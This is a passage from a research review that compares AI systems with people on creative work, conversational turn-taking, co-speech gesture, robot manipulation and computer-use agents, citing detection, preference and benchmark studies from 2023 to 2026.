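The results for video depend heavily on the material. In January 2026 the company Runway reported a test of its own Gen-4.5 model, in which 1,043 people classified 20 short clips as real or generated. They were right about 57% of the time. Runway emphasised that over 90% of participants could not tell the difference reliably, but it counted people as reliable only if they got at least 15 clips right. Someone who is right 57% of the time would score below 15 about nine times in ten, so many of those participants may have had some ability to tell real clips from generated ones.

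People did much better in *Video Reality Test* (2025), which used videos of close-up actions with matching sounds, such as cutting or tapping an object. Human experts distinguished real videos from generated ones with about 81% accuracy, even though the generators included Google's Veo 3.1 Fast. The sound and picture have to match in such videos, so viewers have more ways to notice a mistake.

| Medium and study | Models | Human work | Judges | Result |
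|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, *Bot or not* | ChatGPT | Human-written fiction | 1,498 adults | Readers rated AI higher |
| Literary excerpts, Chakrabarty and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Trained writers | 28 trained writers, 516 others | Both groups preferred AI |
| Novels in translation, Ferstler and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Published translators | 15 avid readers | Readers preferred people in 68% of passages |
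| Voices, Lavan and colleagues | Voice clones | Real voices | Ordinary listeners | Clones passed as human almost as often as people |
| Faces, Gray and colleagues | StyleGAN3 | Photographs | 664 people | Untrained viewers missed most fakes |
| Photographs, Roca and colleagues | Several image generators | Real images | Over 12,500 people | 62% correct |
| Illustration, Alexander | Several image generators | Human artists | About 11,000 people | 60% correct; slight preference for AI |
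| Music, Figueiredo and colleagues | Suno | Independent artists | 308 listeners | 53% correct on random pairs, 66% on similar ones |
| Video, Runway | Gen-4.5 | Real clips | 1,043 people | 57% correct |
| Video with sound, *Video Reality Test* | Veo 3.1 Fast and others | Real videos | Human experts | 81% correct |

### Passing for human work isn't being better

Most of these studies measure whether people can identify AI work, not how good it is. A dull school essay, for example, easily passes for human work. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 readers thought a person had written 54% of the poems by established poets and 52% of the poems by a model. The readers evidently couldn't tell the two apart, but they weren't asked which poems were better.

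Readers can also prefer one version without knowing where it came from. In the study by Ferstler and colleagues, readers generally preferred the human translations, but after reading both versions they identified the AI one in only 17 of 30 comparisons. Some relied on false beliefs, such as that AI doesn't swear.

People rate a work differently depending on who they think made it. In *Bot or not*, readers rated a story higher when they thought a person had written it, whether or not that was true. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants that found a similar bias against writing labeled as AI-generated. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, asked people and models to compare passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4, sometimes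 with the labels switched. A "human" label raised people's preference for a passage by about 14 percentage points and the 13 AI models' preference by about 34.

Lower ratings don't necessarily change what people do. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the beginning of a story that GPT-4 wrote. Those who thought AI wrote it rated it lower, but they were willing to give up as much money and time as the others to read the end.

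The effect can also harm human work. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, an experiment with 2,870 British adults, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found that people who thought a news photograph was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less interested in the outlet and thought less of its quality, even when the photograph was real. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been more likely to suspect a fake.

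A fair comparison of quality therefore has to hide the source. Even then, readers may guess it, as Ferstler and colleagues' readers did, and they tend to prefer the version they believe a person wrote.

### What models still get wrong

Many well-known faults are no longer good evidence about the best systems. Extra fingers and garbled lettering used to give AI images away but are now much less common. When OpenAI introduced its video model Sora 2 in September 2025, it said that in earlier models the ball might jump into the hoop after a missed basketball shot, while in Sora 2 it rebounds off the backboard. The company also said that the model still made plenty of mistakes.

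Image generators have more trouble with exact instructions than with realism. *GenEval 2* (Kamath and colleagues, 2025), which replaced an older test that leading models had almost mastered, found that newer models usually draw the right objects in the right colours but more often get their number and positions wrong. Errors become much more likely as requests get longer. If a model gets each detail right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten details in a request right only 35% of the time. A careful illustrator can check her drawing against the request and correct it.

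Physical plausibility is the hardest requirement for video. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed and colleagues (2025) showed models the start of real videos of physical events and compared their continuations with the rest of the footage. On a scale where 100% means as close as two recordings of the same event, every model scored below a third. The original Sora made the most realistic-looking videos but had one of the lowest scores, so viewers can't judge physical accuracy by how real a video looks.

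Those models are now old, but *Physion-Eval* (2026) found that the problem persists in newer ones. Experts looked for physical errors in videos from five leading systems, all showing events in which physics matters, such as collisions or pouring. They found at least one error in 83% of the third-person videos and 94% of the first-person ones. The choice of events makes these figures much higher than they would be for ordinary clips. An animator might also break the laws of physics, but usually on purpose.

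In long works, the main problem is consistency. Ferstler and colleagues found that quality varied more within a single book in AI translations than in human ones. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that long stories by LLMs most often contradicted themselves about facts and the order of events. For example, a character might phone her brother after he died in an earlier chapter. Human novelists make such mistakes too, and publishers employ editors partly to catch them, so a fair comparison would use either first drafts or edited work for both.

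### Average people and the best people

Preference tests don't measure originality, which many people consider essential to creative work. Burnell and colleagues note that researchers often define creativity as novelty combined with quality, but that the quality of something completely new is particularly hard to judge.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared models with 100,000 people on a narrower test, which was to name ten words as different from one another as possible. A program scores the distance between the words' meanings, so "cat, dog, horse" would score badly and "cat, justice, volcano" well. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the human sample averaged higher than any model, and the top tenth did better still.

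The study included only models released by 2024, so it doesn't show where the best current ones would rank. Naming unrelated words is also a much narrower task than writing a novel, and the models' scores rose when the researchers suggested a strategy for choosing the words. It is still useful to distinguish average people from exceptional ones, because a model that beats the average person by avoiding weak answers may be no closer to matching the people who have the best ideas. Appel and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Koivisto and Grassini that fits this explanation, in which people gave common or poor answers more often than AI did.

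Originality can also be judged across a whole set of works. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite research in which AI assistance made writers' stories less varied as a group. Readers can notice this only by comparing many stories, as a publisher might, and each story could still win a blind comparison with an average human one.

### Can a model produce what it doesn't understand?

People usually understand more than they can produce. Most readers can follow a good novel but couldn't write one. West and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models can produce more than they understand, because they learn to reproduce expert work without first acquiring the understanding experts need.

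The researchers tested understanding by asking models to pick the right answer from several options and to answer questions about what they had just produced. Models often matched or beat people at producing answers, but did worse than people at choosing between answers or explaining their own. A single model did both tasks for text, but for images the researchers had to combine the image generator Midjourney with separate programs that could interpret pictures. The gap for images therefore doesn't show that any one program produces things it doesn't understand.

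Some later tests, on models that can both read and produce images, found a gap in the opposite direction. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu et al., 2025) tested whether such models could apply their understanding when producing images. A model may correctly calculate three minus one, for instance, yet draw the wrong number of apples when the request gives the number as a subtraction. Performance improved considerably when the models wrote out their reasoning first. These models seemed to understand more than they could show in a picture, but most were open research models, so the result may not apply to the best commercial systems.

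Similar inconsistencies appear in text. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) describes how GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, supplied a word that didn't fit it, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme. A person can also know a rule, break it and notice the mistake, but someone who can explain a simple rhyme scheme would rarely fail to find a rhyme.

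Ferstler and colleagues' results suggest that the original paradox may still hold for literary judgement. Their models produced translations that readers found acceptable, but all the AI models and other automatic methods used to judge the translations favoured the AI versions that readers had liked less. This may reflect a bias towards AI style rather than a lack of understanding. Either way, a model that can write readable prose may not reliably judge which prose people will enjoy.

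These findings are hard to describe as a single gap. Depending on the model and the task, a model can produce a convincing picture without being able to explain it, or explain a request correctly and then draw it wrongly.

### What good output shows about intelligence

Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy separates the ability to produce an output from the ability to decide what it should be. A camera produces excellent images, but the photographer makes almost all the decisions about them. A voice clone can read a foolish speech as convincingly as a wise one, because somebody else chose the words. A realistic voice or face is therefore very weak evidence of intelligence, even when it fools nearly everyone.

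A good translation of a novel is better evidence, because the translator has to resolve thousands of ambiguities, keep each character's voice distinct and remember what happened earlier. A model might still succeed by combining patterns it learned from existing translations. To reduce this problem, Ferstler and colleagues chose books whose English translations first appeared in 2025 or 2026. A model that has never seen a translation of a book can't copy one, though it can still draw on translations of other books.

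A model's output is most informative when it has to meet unfamiliar requirements that others can check. Researchers could ask a model for an illustrated manual for a machine that doesn't exist, then change the position of one gear. A designer who understood the machine would redraw every part that the gear touches and correct the instructions that mention those parts. Doing this reliably for many new machines would be much better evidence of general intelligence than producing a beautiful picture of a machine.

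## Can models coordinate speech, gesture and action as people do?

Current AI systems can partly coordinate speech, gesture and action, but they are much less reliable than people when something changes mid-task. Some voice systems reply in well under a second, and in one 2026 test a model's gestures matched speech about as well as recorded human gestures did. Robots and computer agents still often fail at tasks people find easy.

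To coordinate speech, gesture and action as people do, a system must keep adjusting them as the world or a listener responds. A mechanic teaching her nephew to change a bicycle tyre, for example, lifts a lever as she says "this one", slows down when he looks lost, and stops if the wheel starts to roll away. A video generator could produce a clip of the same lesson with the words and hand movements synchronised, but the clip would continue whether or not he was following.

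### Taking turns in conversation

In 2009, Tanya Stivers and colleagues measured how quickly people answered yes-or-no questions in ten languages. The average gap was about 0.2 seconds, ranging from almost nothing in Japanese to nearly half a second in Danish.

Older voice assistants wait for silence, turn the speech into text, pass the text to a language model and read out its reply. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) notes that such chains are often slow and that each stage can add to the errors of the one before. Full-duplex systems listen while they speak, as people do. In one common design, a single model divides time into slices of a fraction of a second. In each slice, it takes in what the user is saying and produces the next piece of its own speech, or silence, so it receives any interruption while it is still talking. Most such models still need a separate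 component to help decide whose turn it is.

That decision is hard because someone who says "I'd like a table for..." and pauses hasn't finished, and someone who says "mm-hm" doesn't want the other person to stop. As *TASTE2* (2026) explains, Full-Duplex-Bench therefore tests whether a model waits through pauses, gives brief feedback such as "mm-hm", replies promptly when the user has finished, and stops when the user interrupts. A model that always started talking would do well on the last two and badly on the first. A later version, described in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), adds harder cases, such as a third person talking to the user while the model is speaking.

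The delays that researchers reported in 2026 vary enormously:

| Who or what | What the figure covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| People, ten languages | Average gap before an answer | 0.2 s |
| VAP | Median time to detect the end of a turn, without replying | 0.37 s |
| HiThink Turn | Average time to a spoken reply, in its developers' test | 0.63 s |
| BayLing-Duplex | Average time to a spoken reply | 5.57 s |

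VAP, which predicts who is about to speak, was the strongest of 14 systems in *TurnBench* (2026). It caught about 85% of turn endings and 95% of interruptions, but took a median of almost a second to detect an interruption. The systems tested raised the most false alarms in casual conversation, where people often say "mm-hm". According to *D2* (2026), BayLing-Duplex responded after every interruption but took more than five seconds, and it wrongly started talking during 28% of artificial pauses. These figures come from different recordings, so only the large differences between them mean much.

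*HiThink Turn* (2026) shows how much can depend on the rule for when a system acts. At first, the system responded to an interruption only when it judged that a reply was due. Its developers then let it respond as soon as it recognised either an interruption or the need for a reply. Successful responses rose from 89% to 98%, and the average time to a decision fell from 3.4 to 1.3 seconds. The model's predictions were the same under both rules, so it had already detected what it needed and the first rule had made it wait.

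*TASTE2* found a trade-off between short delays and coherent replies. People face the same problem, for example when they answer a question before hearing the end of it.

Systems that reply promptly can still sound artificial. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to short conversations and made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was a person. They identified real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, but took the nine AI systems for human only 7% to 31% of the time. The systems came close to people at keeping to the point and remembering what the other speaker had said, but they did worse on rhythm, stress and emotion, and seldom hesitated or said "um". Passing for human therefore seems much harder in a conversation than in a recording, where voice clones do almost as well as real voices.

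The study can't show how well the systems time their turns, because the researchers equalised the pauses and left out many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems could not yet imitate. The judgements date from September 2025 or earlier and cover systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer systems may do better.

### Movement that looks human and movement that fits the words

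A gesture generator takes recorded speech, a transcript or both, and produces a series of joint angles that animate a figure. It learns from motion-capture recordings of people talking. Many recent systems start with random movement and refine it step by step until it resembles the movement in those recordings.

The GENEA Challenges, a series of competitions between gesture generators, showed that movement can look natural without having anything to do with the words. For the 2022 round, described in *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023), every team used the same recordings and the organisers animated the same figure with each team's results. In the first round, in 2020, some systems produced movement that looked good but did not depend on the speech at all, and raters still gave them fairly high marks for fit with the speech. Across clips, ratings of fit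 and realism had a correlation of more than 0.5, even though the organisers had told raters to ignore realism when judging fit.

Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, measure the realism of gestures separately from their fit with speech. To measure realism, they show raters two silent videos and ask which figure moves more like a real person. To measure fit, they show two videos with identical movement, one with the original speech and one with different speech by the same speaker, and ask which speech the movement fits better. If a system's gestures are unrelated to the speech, raters will pick the original about half the time.

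Their first round covered six systems and recorded human movement. *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (2026), a supplement to the study, adds a seventh system, Seamless. The win rates below, calculated from its ratings, estimate how often raters watching without sound would prefer each system to recorded human movement.

| Source of movement | Realism: wins against recorded people | Fit: score for choosing the original speech |
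|---|---|---|
| Recorded people | 50% by definition | 74% |
| Seamless | 49% | 75% |
| ConvoFusion | 45% | 50% |
| RAG-Gesture | 43% | 49% |
| HoloGest | 42% | 60% |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 41% | 57% |
| AMUSE | 15% | 52% |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 8% | 61% |

With the sound off, ConvoFusion and RAG-Gesture look almost as realistic as people, but their gestures fit a randomly chosen sentence as well as the one they were generated for. DiffuseStyleGesture looks the least realistic but fits the words better than every other system except Seamless. Earlier studies reported that five of the first six systems fit speech nearly as well as human recordings or better, probably because attractive movement raised the raters' scores.

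The result for Seamless is impressive, particularly because its developers trained it on a different set of recordings, but it doesn't show that the model gestures as well as a person. The human recordings contain tracking errors, which lower the standard the model has to meet. The clips last only 7 to 12 seconds, and a mask hides the figure's face. Even recorded people score only 74% for fit, partly because a simple beat of the hand can suit many sentences.

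Gestures that carry meaning need a separate test. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026) compares four systems with recorded people on 15 sequences chosen because they contain many gestures that depict or point at something. Raters judge the timing of the gestures separately from how well they match the content of the speech. The study does not include Seamless, so it can't show how well Seamless would do on such clips.

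### Gesturing to someone who is there

Most gesture generators have the whole recording before they start. *MIBURI* (2026) points out that they tend to rely on later speech and run slowly. Animators can accept this, but it rules out live conversation. People's hands also usually start moving before the related word, and a program can't reliably reproduce that timing without access to what the speaker is about to say.

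One solution is to plan speech and gesture together. *Gelina* (2025) describes a model that alternates between pieces of speech and movement in a single sequence, so each piece can depend on the speech and movement before it. Raters found its gestures about as well synchronised with speech as those of the best gesture-only system tested. *MIBURI* and *LiveGesture Streamable Co-Speech Gesture Generation Model* (2026) describe animated figures that gesture while they hold a spoken conversation, and *RoboGesture* (2026) does the same for humanoid robots. *RoboGesture* reports that people preferred its gestures to those of other systems, but this doesn't show how they compare with a person's.

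Researchers know far less about whether systems adjust to a listener. *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (2023) added a third rating, for how well a figure's movement suited what the other person was saying and doing, and the best systems scored barely above chance. According to *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026), the few projects on pointing at real locations have used different data and tests, so nobody can compare their results directly. A system that produces convincing gestures may still be unable to point to the right place.

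### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bread on the plate", and produces motor commands. Developers usually start with a model that already connects images with text. They then train it on recordings of people steering a robot through tasks, so it learns to predict how far to move and turn the gripper and when to close it. The robot makes a short movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the model predicts the next movement.

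In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, but the company chose the tasks and scored the attempts. *DAM-VLA* (2026) also reports a test by a system's own developers. The robot successfully picked up and placed objects in 91% of attempts in familiar conditions and 82% with new objects, backgrounds and distractions, compared with 66% and 60% for an existing system.

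In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks and compared pairs of models without knowing which was which. This more independent method makes it harder to favour a particular model, but the resulting ranking does not compare models with people.

Absolute success rates can be very low. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested seven models on an inexpensive robot, with everyday tasks such as folding a towel and opening a toy-sized oven. ACT, an older method not built on a language model, succeeded in 18% of its 90-second attempts in familiar conditions and 8% in unfamiliar ones. A healthy adult could put bread on a plate in a few seconds and would almost never fail. However, ACT's scores are a poor guide to how well the best current robots perform.

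Robots have particular trouble when objects move. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), the baseline model made 40 attempts at each task. It succeeded in 61% of attempts at two tasks with still objects, such as covering a block with a box, and in 29% at two tasks in changing scenes, such as picking up a tomato. The tasks also differed in other ways, so movement may not explain the whole gap, but we would expect such a gap if the robot were acting on an outdated view of the scene.

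A robot can also succeed without connecting words to actions. *LangForce* (2026) tested models on 24 simulated household tasks. A model that received only images succeeded 44.7% of the time, while those that also received instructions succeeded 47.8% to 52.6% of the time. The task was apparently clear from most scenes, as it might be when a bottle sits beside an open cabinet. Testing whether a robot understands its instructions would require scenes in which several tasks were equally likely.

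### Working at a computer

Controlling a computer takes no arms or hands, so an agent doing it avoids many of a robot's physical difficulties. It looks at a screenshot, decides what to do, and clicks or types. On an older test whose tasks take people about two minutes, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeds 83.5% of the time.

*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, is much harder. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses by finding receipts in an email account, checking them against bank records, following a company's rules and responding to a message that arrives halfway through. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints that earn partial credit, but a task counts as complete only if the whole result is right.

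| Model | Tasks completed | Partial credit | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |

An expenses claim with one wrong account code might earn most of the partial credit, but the employee still wouldn't get her money. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks. No model completed any task that would take a person more than about two and three-quarter hours.

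These scores are from June 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Later results may not be directly comparable because test conditions can differ. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, let agents run typed commands directly as well as use the mouse and keyboard, which most of the official comparisons did not allow.

Two people who worked on the test completed each task to check that it was possible, so their success isn't a baseline for ordinary computer users, many of whom would also make mistakes in a long expenses claim. The short tasks give a more useful comparison. Of the tasks a skilled person could finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard.

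In one task, a pop-up advertisement drifts across a travel website. The agent sees the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. A person would close the pop-up without thinking about it. Failures like this fit the idea that models lack coordination, but only six of the 108 tasks involve a screen that keeps changing like this, so these tasks can't account for most of the low score.

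### Is the problem intelligence, hardware, data or speed?

Burnell and colleagues distinguish between deciding on an output and executing it, but speed does not fit wholly into either category. They regard speed as partly cognitive because a system with a poor strategy takes longer to solve a problem, but a slow processor or network connection also causes delay.

Researchers could find the source of a failure by changing one thing at a time. If an agent can close a pop-up that stays still but not one that moves, its problem is speed. If it chooses the right button but clicks beside it, its problem is execution. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) mentions a smartphone agent that could identify the right part of the screen but still miss it by a small distance. If a robot fails at a task that a person can do by steering it through its cameras, the hardware is good enough.

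By these standards, most of the failures in *OSWorld 2.0* were poor decisions. The agents could generally click, type and write code, but they forgot requirements, overlooked messages that changed the task, and guessed when they should have asked. In weaker attempts at one task, the agent submitted a visa-related application without the necessary financial evidence, although it could have asked the user for it. Agents sometimes noticed a mistake and carried on anyway, and they spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from or repairing errors. The same pattern of monitoring without control appears in tests of metacognition.

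The evidence from gesture points towards training data instead. The systems that Nagy and colleagues first tested learned from BEAT2, which has about 60 hours of recordings, while the Seamless model learned from more than 4,000 hours. The systems also differ in design, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the Seamless model has only 250 million parameters, far fewer than a leading language model, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Fitting gestures to speech for ten seconds evidently doesn't require general intelligence, so the earlier systems' failure at this task was poor evidence that they lacked general intelligence.

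The voice systems in Li and colleagues' study mostly had trouble with execution. What they said made sense, but their rhythm and emphasis were wrong. Delay is harder to classify, because faster hardware would shorten it, but a system that predicted better could also reply sooner without faster hardware. People's nerves are slow compared with computer chips, yet people answer quickly because they predict when the other person will finish.

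Failures are hardest to diagnose in robots. The hardware can often do the task, since people have steered similar robots through it to produce the training data. Those recordings are scarce compared with the text available to a language model, so a lack of data is a likely cause of failure. But a vision-language-action model often turns images into movements without stating a plan, so when it drops a tomato, a success rate can't show whether it chose the wrong grip or used the right grip badly.

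Even with the drifting pop-up, speed is only part of the problem. The test made the agents wait three seconds after every action, and a person working from screenshots several seconds old would miss the button too. But after a miss or two, she would probably realise that it was moving and click where it was about to be. An agent that kept clicking on the old position would also be failing to allow for the movement, and a faster computer might hide that failure without fixing it.
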